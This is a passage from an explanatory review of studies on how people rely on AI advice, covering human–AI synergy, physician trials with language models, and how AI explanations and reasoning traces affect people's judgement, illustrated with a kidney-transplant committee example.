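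The third experiment offers better evidence of how well people can tell right advice from wrong. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They followed wrong advice 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for participants without payment or feedback, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice was therefore 34.5 percentage points instead of 7.6, which means they chose better when to follow advice and didn't just follow it less often. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Participants probably improved partly because they thought harder about the puzzles, since accuracy without the chatbot also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%.

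Even these participants followed more than half of the wrong advice. The kidney committee would struggle to reproduce their conditions, because it learns a transplant's outcome only after months or years and never gets feedback on its value weights.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

The doctor in the example had to answer yes or no, but people can often decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes them less likely to decline. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions that their AI almost always got wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*.

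In one experiment with 310 people, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask the AI. The rate also fell, from 35% to 1%, in a later experiment where the advice appeared automatically, so the effect did not depend on people choosing to ask. Across the conditions with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right, in addition to answering questions they would otherwise have left blank. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the experiment that measured it.

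Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants cannot have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong. That follows if we judge delegation by its outcomes, but participants could still have been making the best use of what they knew. Nobody had told them how unreliable the AI was on these questions. When the researchers tried three stronger commercial models, all three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly, so a participant used to such models might reasonably have expected good answers. Participants also lost no money for wrong answers.

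In the experiments with money, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so a question was worth answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, people declined 41% of the time without AI and 8% with it. Correct answers made up 27% of all responses without AI and 16% with it. At those rates, people lost about half a cent per question without AI and about six cents with it. Money did make people with AI more cautious, since they declined only 2% of the time when nothing was at stake, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

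We don't know whether the same thing happens when an AI is usually right, and film trivia is very different from medicine. Still, the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested rarely answered that two patients were too close to call. If a committee becomes more decisive under the influence of such a model, it may choose between patients when it would otherwise have ordered another test or admitted that it couldn't decide between them.

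### When deferring is reasonable

When two answers conflict and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a person should follow the AI if it is more likely to be right in similar cases. In the 100 forecasts, the AI is right in 71% of the disagreements, so the doctor should defer to it unless something marks a case as an exception, as the rare condition does. She may also know something missing from the file, such as that a patient has stopped taking his medication. Feeling confident is a weaker reason to override the AI, unless she has checked that she tends to be right when she feels sure.

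One kind of mistake is often worse than another. In Hullman and colleagues' flight example, one possible scoring rule pays a participant 50 cents for booking a punctual flight and takes away $1 for booking a late one. Declining a punctual flight loses 50 cents, and declining a late one earns 80 cents. Under this rule, the participant should decline a flight if its chance of delay is above about 36%. If the chance is 40%, an AI that predicts a punctual flight is probably right, but the participant should still not book.

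A doctor can accept an AI's forecast without accepting its recommendation. If the AI predicts that a kidney will probably work for five years, the doctor still has to decide whether that chance is good enough. The answer depends on how bad a failed transplant would be compared with leaving the patient waiting. That is a value judgment, and the AI's forecasting record doesn't qualify it to make one.

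Deferring to AI can also cause harm that builds up over many cases. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors who used AI during endoscopies, which found that repeated deference can erode the ability to make a diagnosis unaided. A doctor may be right to follow a more accurate AI each time, but after some years may be unable to notice when it fails.

### Reliance without a right answer

Neither standard applies directly to the choice between two patients. Researchers need a right answer to grade by outcomes, and Guo and colleagues' method also requires a rule for scoring decisions. Hullman and colleagues limit their account to decisions that researchers can score the same way for every participant. If committee members weigh waiting time differently, no such scoring rule exists until they agree on one.

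Once the committee has agreed on its weights, it can grade its decisions against them. In the earlier example, the committee counted a year of waiting as much as a year of life gained and so preferred Patient D to Patient C, while the AI gave waiting less weight and preferred C. The committee over-relies by its own standard if it follows the AI in choosing C over D, but not if it follows the AI in choosing A over B. Discrimination is then the rate at which members accept recommendations that fit the committee's weights minus the rate at which they accept recommendations that don't.

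When the AI and the committee agree, as in Cases A and B, the committee may be least likely to notice that the AI undervalues waiting. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose between AI advisers on personal and moral questions, cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The committee might therefore benefit from reading the AI's reasons in some of the cases where it agrees with the AI.

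The committee's weights may also change, and sometimes they should. A member who picks C after reading the AI's reasons may now think waiting matters less than she had supposed, or she may have assumed that the AI knew better. Her vote is the same either way. The committee could find out more by giving her a new pair to decide without the AI, in which one patient would gain four more years of life and the other has waited six years longer. If she has halved the weight she gives to waiting, she will choose the patient who would gain more years. If she only deferred to the AI, she will probably go back to her old rule and choose the one who has waited longer.

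## Whether people with AI advice decide better than either alone

In the hundred transplant forecasts, the doctor did better with the AI's advice than without it, but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found the same pattern on average. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI, and the two together did the same task.

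Some experiments counted right answers and others measured errors or quality, so the researchers put all 370 results on one scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the two averages differ by 5 points.

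People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), or about 6 points on that test, so there was augmentation. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.23, or about 2 points, so on average there was no synergy. This second comparison is demanding because the researchers could pick the better party after seeing both scores, while a hospital has to choose beforehand.

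The results varied widely between experiments, and two features accounted for part of the variation.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People chose among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People created open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

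Choosing between two patients is a decision task (second row), and drafting a letter to explain the choice is a creation task (third row). The estimated gain for creation tasks rests on only 34 results, so the true gain might be zero, but the difference between decision and creation tasks was statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with experiments that used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When classifying bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But people had the final say in more than 95% of the systems studied. Someone who mostly keeps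 her own answers gives up little accuracy if she is better than the AI at the task, but a lot if she is worse, so part of the pattern may come from who has the final say.

All these experiments predate current language models. The averages depend on how good the AI systems of the time were, so they are not reliable forecasts for a hospital that installs a current one. The finding that results depend on whether the person or the AI is better alone is more likely to hold for current systems.

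### Feedback and explanations

Explanations made no significant difference to synergy in the meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspect that participants had too little chance to learn when the AI was right. They reexamined the 74 papers and found only 10 in which any participants received feedback on outcomes. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

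In experiments with explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was positive (g = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48), though the interval includes a small loss. Feedback made no clear difference when there were no explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

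This is a correlation between studies. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four papers, going by Berger and colleagues' list. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, the participants and the AI were evenly matched. Evenly matched partners have more to gain from each other, with or without feedback. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the study characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, and the direction of the effect held each time. But with so few papers, these adjustments can't rule out many other explanations.

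An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to receive explanations only, feedback only, both, or neither. Everyone would see the same cases and use the same AI. After a training round, all four groups would decide new cases without feedback, to show whether they had learned to tell good advice from bad. If Berger and colleagues are right, the group that received both should beat, or come closest to beating, whichever of the person and the AI does better alone.

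### What synergy requires

A person can improve on an AI only where the person is right and the AI is wrong. There were ten such cases among the hundred forecasts. If the doctor had made all 20 of the AI's mistakes and 15 more of her own, there would have been no such cases, and she could only have lowered the AI's score. If she had been right every time the AI was wrong, there would have been 20 such cases. Her accuracy is 65% in all three versions, so the number of AI mistakes she could correct depends on how far her errors differ from the AI's.

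One source of such differences is information that only the human has, such as something a patient told the doctor that nobody entered in the file. Another can be training, if the doctor learned from kinds of patients who rarely appear in the AI's data.

The doctor must also recognise the cases where she should keep her own answer. She beats the AI only if she rescues more cases by rejecting wrong advice than she loses by rejecting right advice:

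cases only she gets right × share of wrong advice rejected > cases only the AI gets right × share of right advice rejected

With the old screen, she got 10 × 50% = 5 cases right that the AI got wrong, and 25 × 30% = 7.5 cases wrong that the AI got right, so she scored 2.5 points lower than the AI.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament with good conditions for synergy, because writers had designed the questions to exploit the different weaknesses of people and AI. The 23 experienced players competed in teams, each with two AI systems. On the questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw the AI systems' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate's were right 59.4% of the time. The final answers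 were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for always picking the better of the two AI answers.

So synergy is possible when the AI alone does better than people alone, though the questions in ordinary work aren't designed to produce it. The players also had time to learn about their AI teammates. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. When one AI repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. A committee that consults a second model should therefore be careful about treating its agreement as confirmation.

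### Combining answers without discussion

The hospital could also use a formula to choose between the two answers. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied combinations in which a person and a program classify images separately and a statistical model merges their answers based on how confident each is. The model has to estimate how well each one's confidence predicts a correct answer, because people and programs express confidence differently.

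Suppose past cases show that the AI's forecasts are right 80% of the time, and that the doctor's are right 70% of the time when she is fairly sure and 90% when she is very sure. For simplicity, suppose also that transplants succeed and fail equally often, and that the AI's and the doctor's errors are independent. The odds of being right are then 4 to 1 for the AI, 7 to 3 for the doctor when she is fairly sure, and 9 to 1 when she is very sure.

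If a fairly sure doctor disagrees with the AI, the odds in the AI's favour are 4 ÷ 2.33, or about 1.7 to 1. The AI is right in 63% of such cases, so the formula gives the AI's answer. If a very sure doctor disagrees, the odds are 4 ÷ 9, and the formula gives the doctor's answer. When a fairly sure doctor agrees with the AI, the odds are 4 × 2.33, or about 9.3 to 1, so their shared answer is right about 90% of the time. That figure is too high if the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which applies the approach to language models, therefore estimates the correlation between human and machine judgements from the data.

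Berger and colleagues consider synergy well documented when a formula combines a person's answer with an AI's, whereas results are mixed when people interact with AI advice. The formula applies the same rule however authoritative the AI's answer looks, but it receives only the doctor's answer and her confidence. In a discussion, she could tell the AI that the patient has stopped taking his medication, and it could revise its forecast. But once she has read its forecast, her answer is no longer independent. Recording both answers before any discussion, as the trivia teams did, preserves independent answers and still lets the two share information afterwards.

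The formula also needs past cases with known answers, so it can help forecast transplant survival but not choose between two patients.

### Physicians with language models

According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 results in the meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings. Trials with physicians show how professionals use the newer systems, although most of these trials use written cases.

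Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with GPT-4 may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out.

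In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After answering each question, they saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, while the AI's answers were right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions (calculated from the counts in the paper). Physicians with AI advice were therefore more accurate than physicians alone (augmentation) but less accurate than the AI alone (no synergy).

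Physicians were initially right and the AI wrong in 48 decisions, and they kept their answer in 31 of them. In 171 decisions, physicians were initially wrong and the AI was right, but they failed to adopt its answer in 61. Accuracy would have been 94% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

The physicians did better when they had a reason to doubt the AI. When they judged that none of the sources supported its answer, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in two of 25 cases, compared with 15 of 23 when they thought at least one source supported it. These numbers are small, and the physicians may have rated the sources generously because they already believed the answer. The study also had no group that answered twice without AI advice, so a second look at the question may account for some of the overall improvement.

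In April 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues ran a randomised trial with harder cases, which they report in a revised version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025). They asked 101 US physicians to write management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but many AI systems working alone wrote better plans than physicians with AI did.

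Physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with GPT-5.4 on average, and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding all its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced plans that outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. So the physicians and GPT-5.4 made different errors, and the physicians missed a chance of synergy. Some of this may be an artefact of the scoring, which rewarded complete plans. A physician may not write down a routine follow-up that she would arrange anyway.

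Like the laboratory studies, these trials found that people advised by an AI that is better than they are rarely outperform it, but the two differ on how people fall short. Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time when they consulted it, whereas the dermatology physicians accepted wrong advice in 35% of the cases where they had started out right. The physicians had expertise to draw on and had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Warning them against over-reliance would address only the smaller part of their shortfall.

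### Caseworkers with a risk score

The strongest evidence from everyday work comes from a child-protection agency in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

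Children whose teams had access to the score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. An index of six such kinds fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Admissions for injury fell by 21%, though the evidence for that result is weaker (p = 0.068). The researchers detected no change in how often children were reported again. They also detected no change in how often children were taken into care, but they had too few cases to detect even a large one.

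The social workers made better decisions with the score, but not by following it. They investigated about as many families as before, and were no more likely to investigate those with high scores. The score summarised a family's past records but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. Discussion notes suggest that the score freed workers from searching through the family's history and drew their attention to what had changed. The usual measures of reliance would not have detected this benefit.

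Grimon and Mills also conclude that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would be synergy. Legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide for any families, so the evidence for synergy comes from a simulation rather than from the randomised trial that supports augmentation. The simulation's result is at least plausible, because the workers had information about every new report that the algorithm lacked.

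### As AI systems improve

AI systems now outperform physicians on some tasks that depend little on private knowledge. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians diagnosed emergency patients from the same written records. According to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*, the model correctly diagnosed 67% of the 76 patients at the first stage, compared with 50% to 55% for the physicians.

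A more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct. Suppose the doctor is right 65% of the time, whether or not the AI is right about the same case, and she rejects 10% of the AI's correct advice. The table shows what share of the AI's wrong advice she would have to reject, in the cases where she is right, to match the AI's accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Cases in 100 only the AI gets right | Cases in 100 only the doctor gets right | Wrong advice she must reject |
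|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24.5 | 19.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 28 | 13 | 22% |
| 90% | 31.5 | 6.5 | 48% |
| 95% | 33.25 | 3.25 | More than 100% |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, a doctor who rejects one in ten of its right recommendations will do worse than the AI alone, even if she catches all its mistakes. The two together can still do better than either alone if she overrides the AI rarely and for good reason. If she knows something missing from the file, for example, she might correct four of the AI's five mistakes in 100 cases and defer on the rest, which would leave only one wrong decision. But as hospitals put more information into their records, she will know fewer facts that the AI lacks.

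Another AI might also catch the mistakes. When Wu and colleagues had models review one another's plans, teams that mixed models from different companies did better than teams in which a company's models reviewed their own work. The person would then have to improve on what several AI systems can do together. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2024) ask why people should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons, if they could do best by always following the AI.

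### Accuracy and value weights

For the kidney committee, the answer depends mostly on the ethical reasons. In *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems*, Parsons (2026), a physician, argues that a diagnosis often has one right answer but that a doctor deciding what to do next has several reasonable options. Researchers can score such decisions, as Wu and colleagues did, but only by deciding how much weight each value gets in the score.

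One study's marking scheme counts a severe harm 24 times as much as a mild one and a moderate harm eight times as much. The researchers chose these weights because the ranking of AI systems stayed stable under them, and they told their expert raters to ignore costs. Grimon and Mills gave equal weight to each of their six kinds of hospital visit, from avoidable emergency visits to confirmed maltreatment. Both choices are defensible, but a patient or parent might weigh the harms differently. A finding that an AI beats people, or that the two together beat either alone, may therefore not hold under other weights.

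Even exact forecasts of the years each patient would gain would not remove the committee's disagreement with its AI over Patients C and D, because the AI would still give waiting less weight than the committee does and choose C. More accurate forecasts would help the committee more if the AI only forecast the years gained and the committee applied its own weights. If a better forecast raised C's expected gain from 9 years to 12, C's score under the committee's rule would rise from 10 to 13, above D's 12, and the committee would switch to C without changing its values. If the forecast rose only to 10 years, the committee would keep D.

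Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work helps, even when everyone agrees on how to score the results.

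## What AI explanations do to people's judgement

When an AI gives reasons along with its advice, people can check them. Suppose the model forecasts for the committee that Patient A would gain nine years of life, and names the survival table it used. A member opens the table, sees that it leaves out patients with Patient A's heart condition, which she could not have learned from the verdict alone, and rejects the forecast.

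The main hope behind showing explanations is that they will help people tell right advice from wrong, but they may persuade people either way. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference to synergy. That average could hide gains and losses that cancel out, if explanations make people accept more right advice and also more wrong advice.

### The cost of checking

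In early experiments, explanations persuaded people more than they helped them catch errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), which included the law-school test questions, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suspected that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. They tested "cognitive forcing", interface features that interrupt a quick decision, such as asking for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. These features reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

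Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment at stake all affected how often they accepted wrong advice. Highlighting the AI's route reduced this overreliance when the maze was hard, because following a marked route is much quicker than finding one.

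The idea can be put as a rule. Checking is worthwhile when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of accepting a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong on one yes-or-no question in five, checking would reveal half of its errors, and a study participant earns 25 cents for each right answer. Checking an answer then earns her 0.2 × 0.5 × 25 = 2.5 cents on average. If she values her time at $12 an hour, that is worth seven and a half seconds, so she may be using her time sensibly when she accepts the AI's answer after a glance. A wrong forecast about a kidney can shorten a patient's life by years, so the same calculation would justify hours of checking.

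An explanation also has to make checking the answer less work than solving the problem from scratch, since otherwise the person could solve it herself. A reference to the right page of Patient A's file meets this condition. The forty-step survival calculation from the earlier example may not, because a doctor could make her own estimate in less time than she would need to follow the steps. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that an explanation helps only as far as it lets someone verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like.

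No explanation can help the committee verify that years gained should count for more than years waited, but an explanation can help members more quickly find where the model's weights differ from the committee's. If the explanation lists a weight of 0.2 points for each year of waiting, a member can compare that with the committee's 1 point in a few seconds, provided that the model used the stated weight.

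People may miss an AI's errors because checking its explanation takes effort, but this doesn't fully explain why they would accept more wrong answers with an explanation than without one. Someone who skips the explanation should do no worse than someone who never had one. If people do accept more wrong answers when given an explanation, that suggests the explanation is persuading them, either through its arguments or just by being there.

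### Explanations from language models

Older systems often explained their answers by highlighting words or listing the most important features. Language models write fluent arguments, which could make their answers easier to check or more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual questions with 308 participants. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also showed its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

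Explanations also brought small gains in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, but they didn't help people catch more of the AI's errors. In that experiment, 240 people judged whether each of 16 used-car prices was reasonable, with advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details.

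The gains came from accepting more of the correct advice (74.6% with explanations, 69.9% without). Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 75%, while the best group scored 66.9%. Greater compliance alone could therefore raise scores, as it did for the doctor with the redesigned screen. Participants also received a fixed fee, so they had little reason to spend time checking the advice.

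When the model's photograph-based and detail-based verdicts agreed, showing both made participants accept right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). The researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. The verdicts also weren't independent, since both came from the same model. A kidney committee could make the same mistake with a model that gives medical, ethical and practical arguments for Patient A. The three arguments may look independent, but a single bias could have produced them all.

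### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

A committee member who has met Patient A may know that she is unsure whether she wants the operation. If this isn't in the file, only that member can use it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons makes people neglect such information.

In one experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then predicted whether each new candidate should be hired. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI didn't have. In the formula that generated the right answers, one extra point for fit multiplied the odds of hiring by about 4.5, compared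 with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each right decision but didn't learn which ones were right. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one paragraph of it, and a third saw three paragraphs, each with a different argument for the recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
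|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group used the extra information they had about personality fit and became much more accurate. But those who saw the AI's reasoning departed from its recommendation less often and improved less. The improvement was about a sixth smaller with extensive reasoning than with none. The reasoning could not have included anything about personality fit, and participants knew that the AI did not have that information.

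Chen and colleagues say this reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge, which is a strong phrase for an effect of this size. Participants disagreed with the AI on about 4.5 of 20 candidates when they saw no reasoning and about 3.7 when they saw extensive reasoning. The smaller accuracy gain may also overstate what people lost. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment, and reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, which left less room for improvement in the second.

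Extensive reasoning reduced disagreements between people and the AI by just under a fifth, both when they had the same information (from 11.3% of decisions to 9.3%) and when people knew more (from 22.7% to 18.3%). Participants relied on the AI less when they had information it lacked, but its arguments swayed them about as much, even though those arguments left out the most important fact.

The text that participants read was also more persuasive than a raw reasoning trace. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model's reasoning from ordinary explanations because it contains doubts and self-checks and isn't designed to persuade. But for the extensive version, they had a model rewrite the trace as three reasons supporting the final decision, in the voice of someone working through the problem. For the brief version, they told it to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide". So the experiment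 is better evidence about tidy summaries than about raw traces. That makes it more relevant to the committee, which will usually see a summary.

### Traces, one-sided arguments and two-sided arguments

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation on problems that their participants could rarely solve. The problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had all finished high school and were split into five groups of 25. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong.

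| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

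The discrimination scores are calculated from the acceptance rates. The paper gives two slightly different sets of accuracy figures, and the table uses the set that matches those rates.

The table shows that people who saw traces accepted far more right answers than people who saw none, and nearly the same number of wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments did. The main difference between these two groups was that people who saw two-sided arguments accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusions that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces made people accept answers regardless of correctness.

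The significance tests also don't fully support the conclusion. People judged answers more accurately with two-sided arguments than with no explanation (p = .032), but the difference in how many wrong answers they accepted was not significant (p = .156), nor was the difference between two-sided arguments and traces (p = .139). People did accept fewer wrong answers with two-sided arguments than with one-sided ones (p = .017). Every test compares the two-sided group with another group, so none directly tests whether traces were better than no explanation. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each discrimination score could easily be off by 13 points either way.

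If traces did help, it may have been because some of them looked bad. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although half of all the answers were wrong, and their accuracy was 55.8%. When they said a trace had not helped, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and their accuracy was 66.7%. Most of the answers in this second group were wrong, so a confusing trace may have worked as a warning, much as self-contradictory explanations did in the study by Kim and colleagues. A model that summarises or tidies a trace may remove that warning.

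People's satisfaction is a poor guide to which explanations to show them. Participants rated one-sided arguments helpful 83.0% of the time and traces only 56.5% of the time, yet they accepted more wrong answers with one-sided arguments than with any other kind of explanation. A hospital that picked the explanation style its doctors found most helpful might pick the one that misled them most.

### Moral arguments with a step missing

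People can judge an answer to a moral question only by examining the argument for it, whereas a mathematical answer is right or wrong whether or not anyone notices. Park and colleagues studied how well people examine such arguments, using 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture. A model had judged whether the conduct in each scenario was acceptable and explained why. The researchers left some explanations intact and put one kind of error into each of the others: a contradiction, an invented detail, or the omission of an important step. Each of the 800 participants read one explanation, said whether it contained an error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

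Participants flagged 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the invented details and 39.4% of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the intact explanations, so omissions raised the flagging rate by only 24 points, compared with 53.5 for contradictions. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers asked every participant whether there was an error.

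Trust closely followed agreement with the verdict (the correlation was 0.82), and people who agreed and trusted more were somewhat less likely to report an error. Judging the reasoning by whether they liked the verdict may partly explain this, but the reasoning also affected agreement and trust. The researchers assigned the errors, and contradictions lowered average agreement from 4.21 to 3.52 and average trust from 3.23 to 2.33. The main difficulty was noticing errors, since people who noticed one reported much less trust (1.99) than people who missed one (3.12), whose trust was close to that of people who had read intact explanations.

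Participants were less likely to report errors in an explanation when it sounded confident. The experiment added phrases such as "without doubt" to some explanations and "perhaps" to others. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hesitant ones. These figures include the intact explanations, so part of the difference could be fewer false alarms. Tone hardly changed participants' agreement with the verdict or their trust.

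For the kidney committee, the omission to watch for in an argument for Patient A is waiting time. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions are harmless, because writers leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. A committee member could make the missing comparison with Patient B's wait herself, if she remembers to.

### What the interface can change

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice may help, but it isn't enough on its own. Every participant in the hiring experiment answered first, and the AI's reasoning still swayed them. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so it doesn't show how much answering first helped. With this step, the committee would at least have a record of what each member thought and could see who changed their vote after reading the model's argument.

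Another approach is to make people stop and think about the AI's output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review a model's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a deliberate mistake in the plan. After a first assessment, some participants had to name an assumption behind one of the plan's steps. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then assessed the work again.

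Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so they again preferred the less effective design. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit and may have done harm. The tasks were ordinary office writing, and each planted mistake was of a different kind, so the result might not carry over to medical decisions. Even so, the assumptions question suits the kidney committee. A member who asks what the case for Patient A assumes will soon find the assumption that years gained matter more than years waited, which is the value weight the committee needs to discuss.

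Two-sided arguments have a disadvantage when a question has one right answer, because half of the model's arguments must then be against the truth. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, one objection to a correct answer was that the integration might contain a mistake. It didn't, but a reader who couldn't do the calculation had no way to rule that out. People who felt sure they knew the answer correctly judged whether the model was right 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% of the time with two-sided arguments, although there were few such cases.

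When the committee chooses between two patients, an honest case can be made for each. Asking the model for both cases would bring Patient B's wait into the discussion even if the model's own verdict gave it little weight. The model could still write a better argument for the patient it favours, even if nobody intended it to. The committee could ask a second model for Patient B's case, or have a member write it. None of these experiments tested two-sided arguments on a choice between values.

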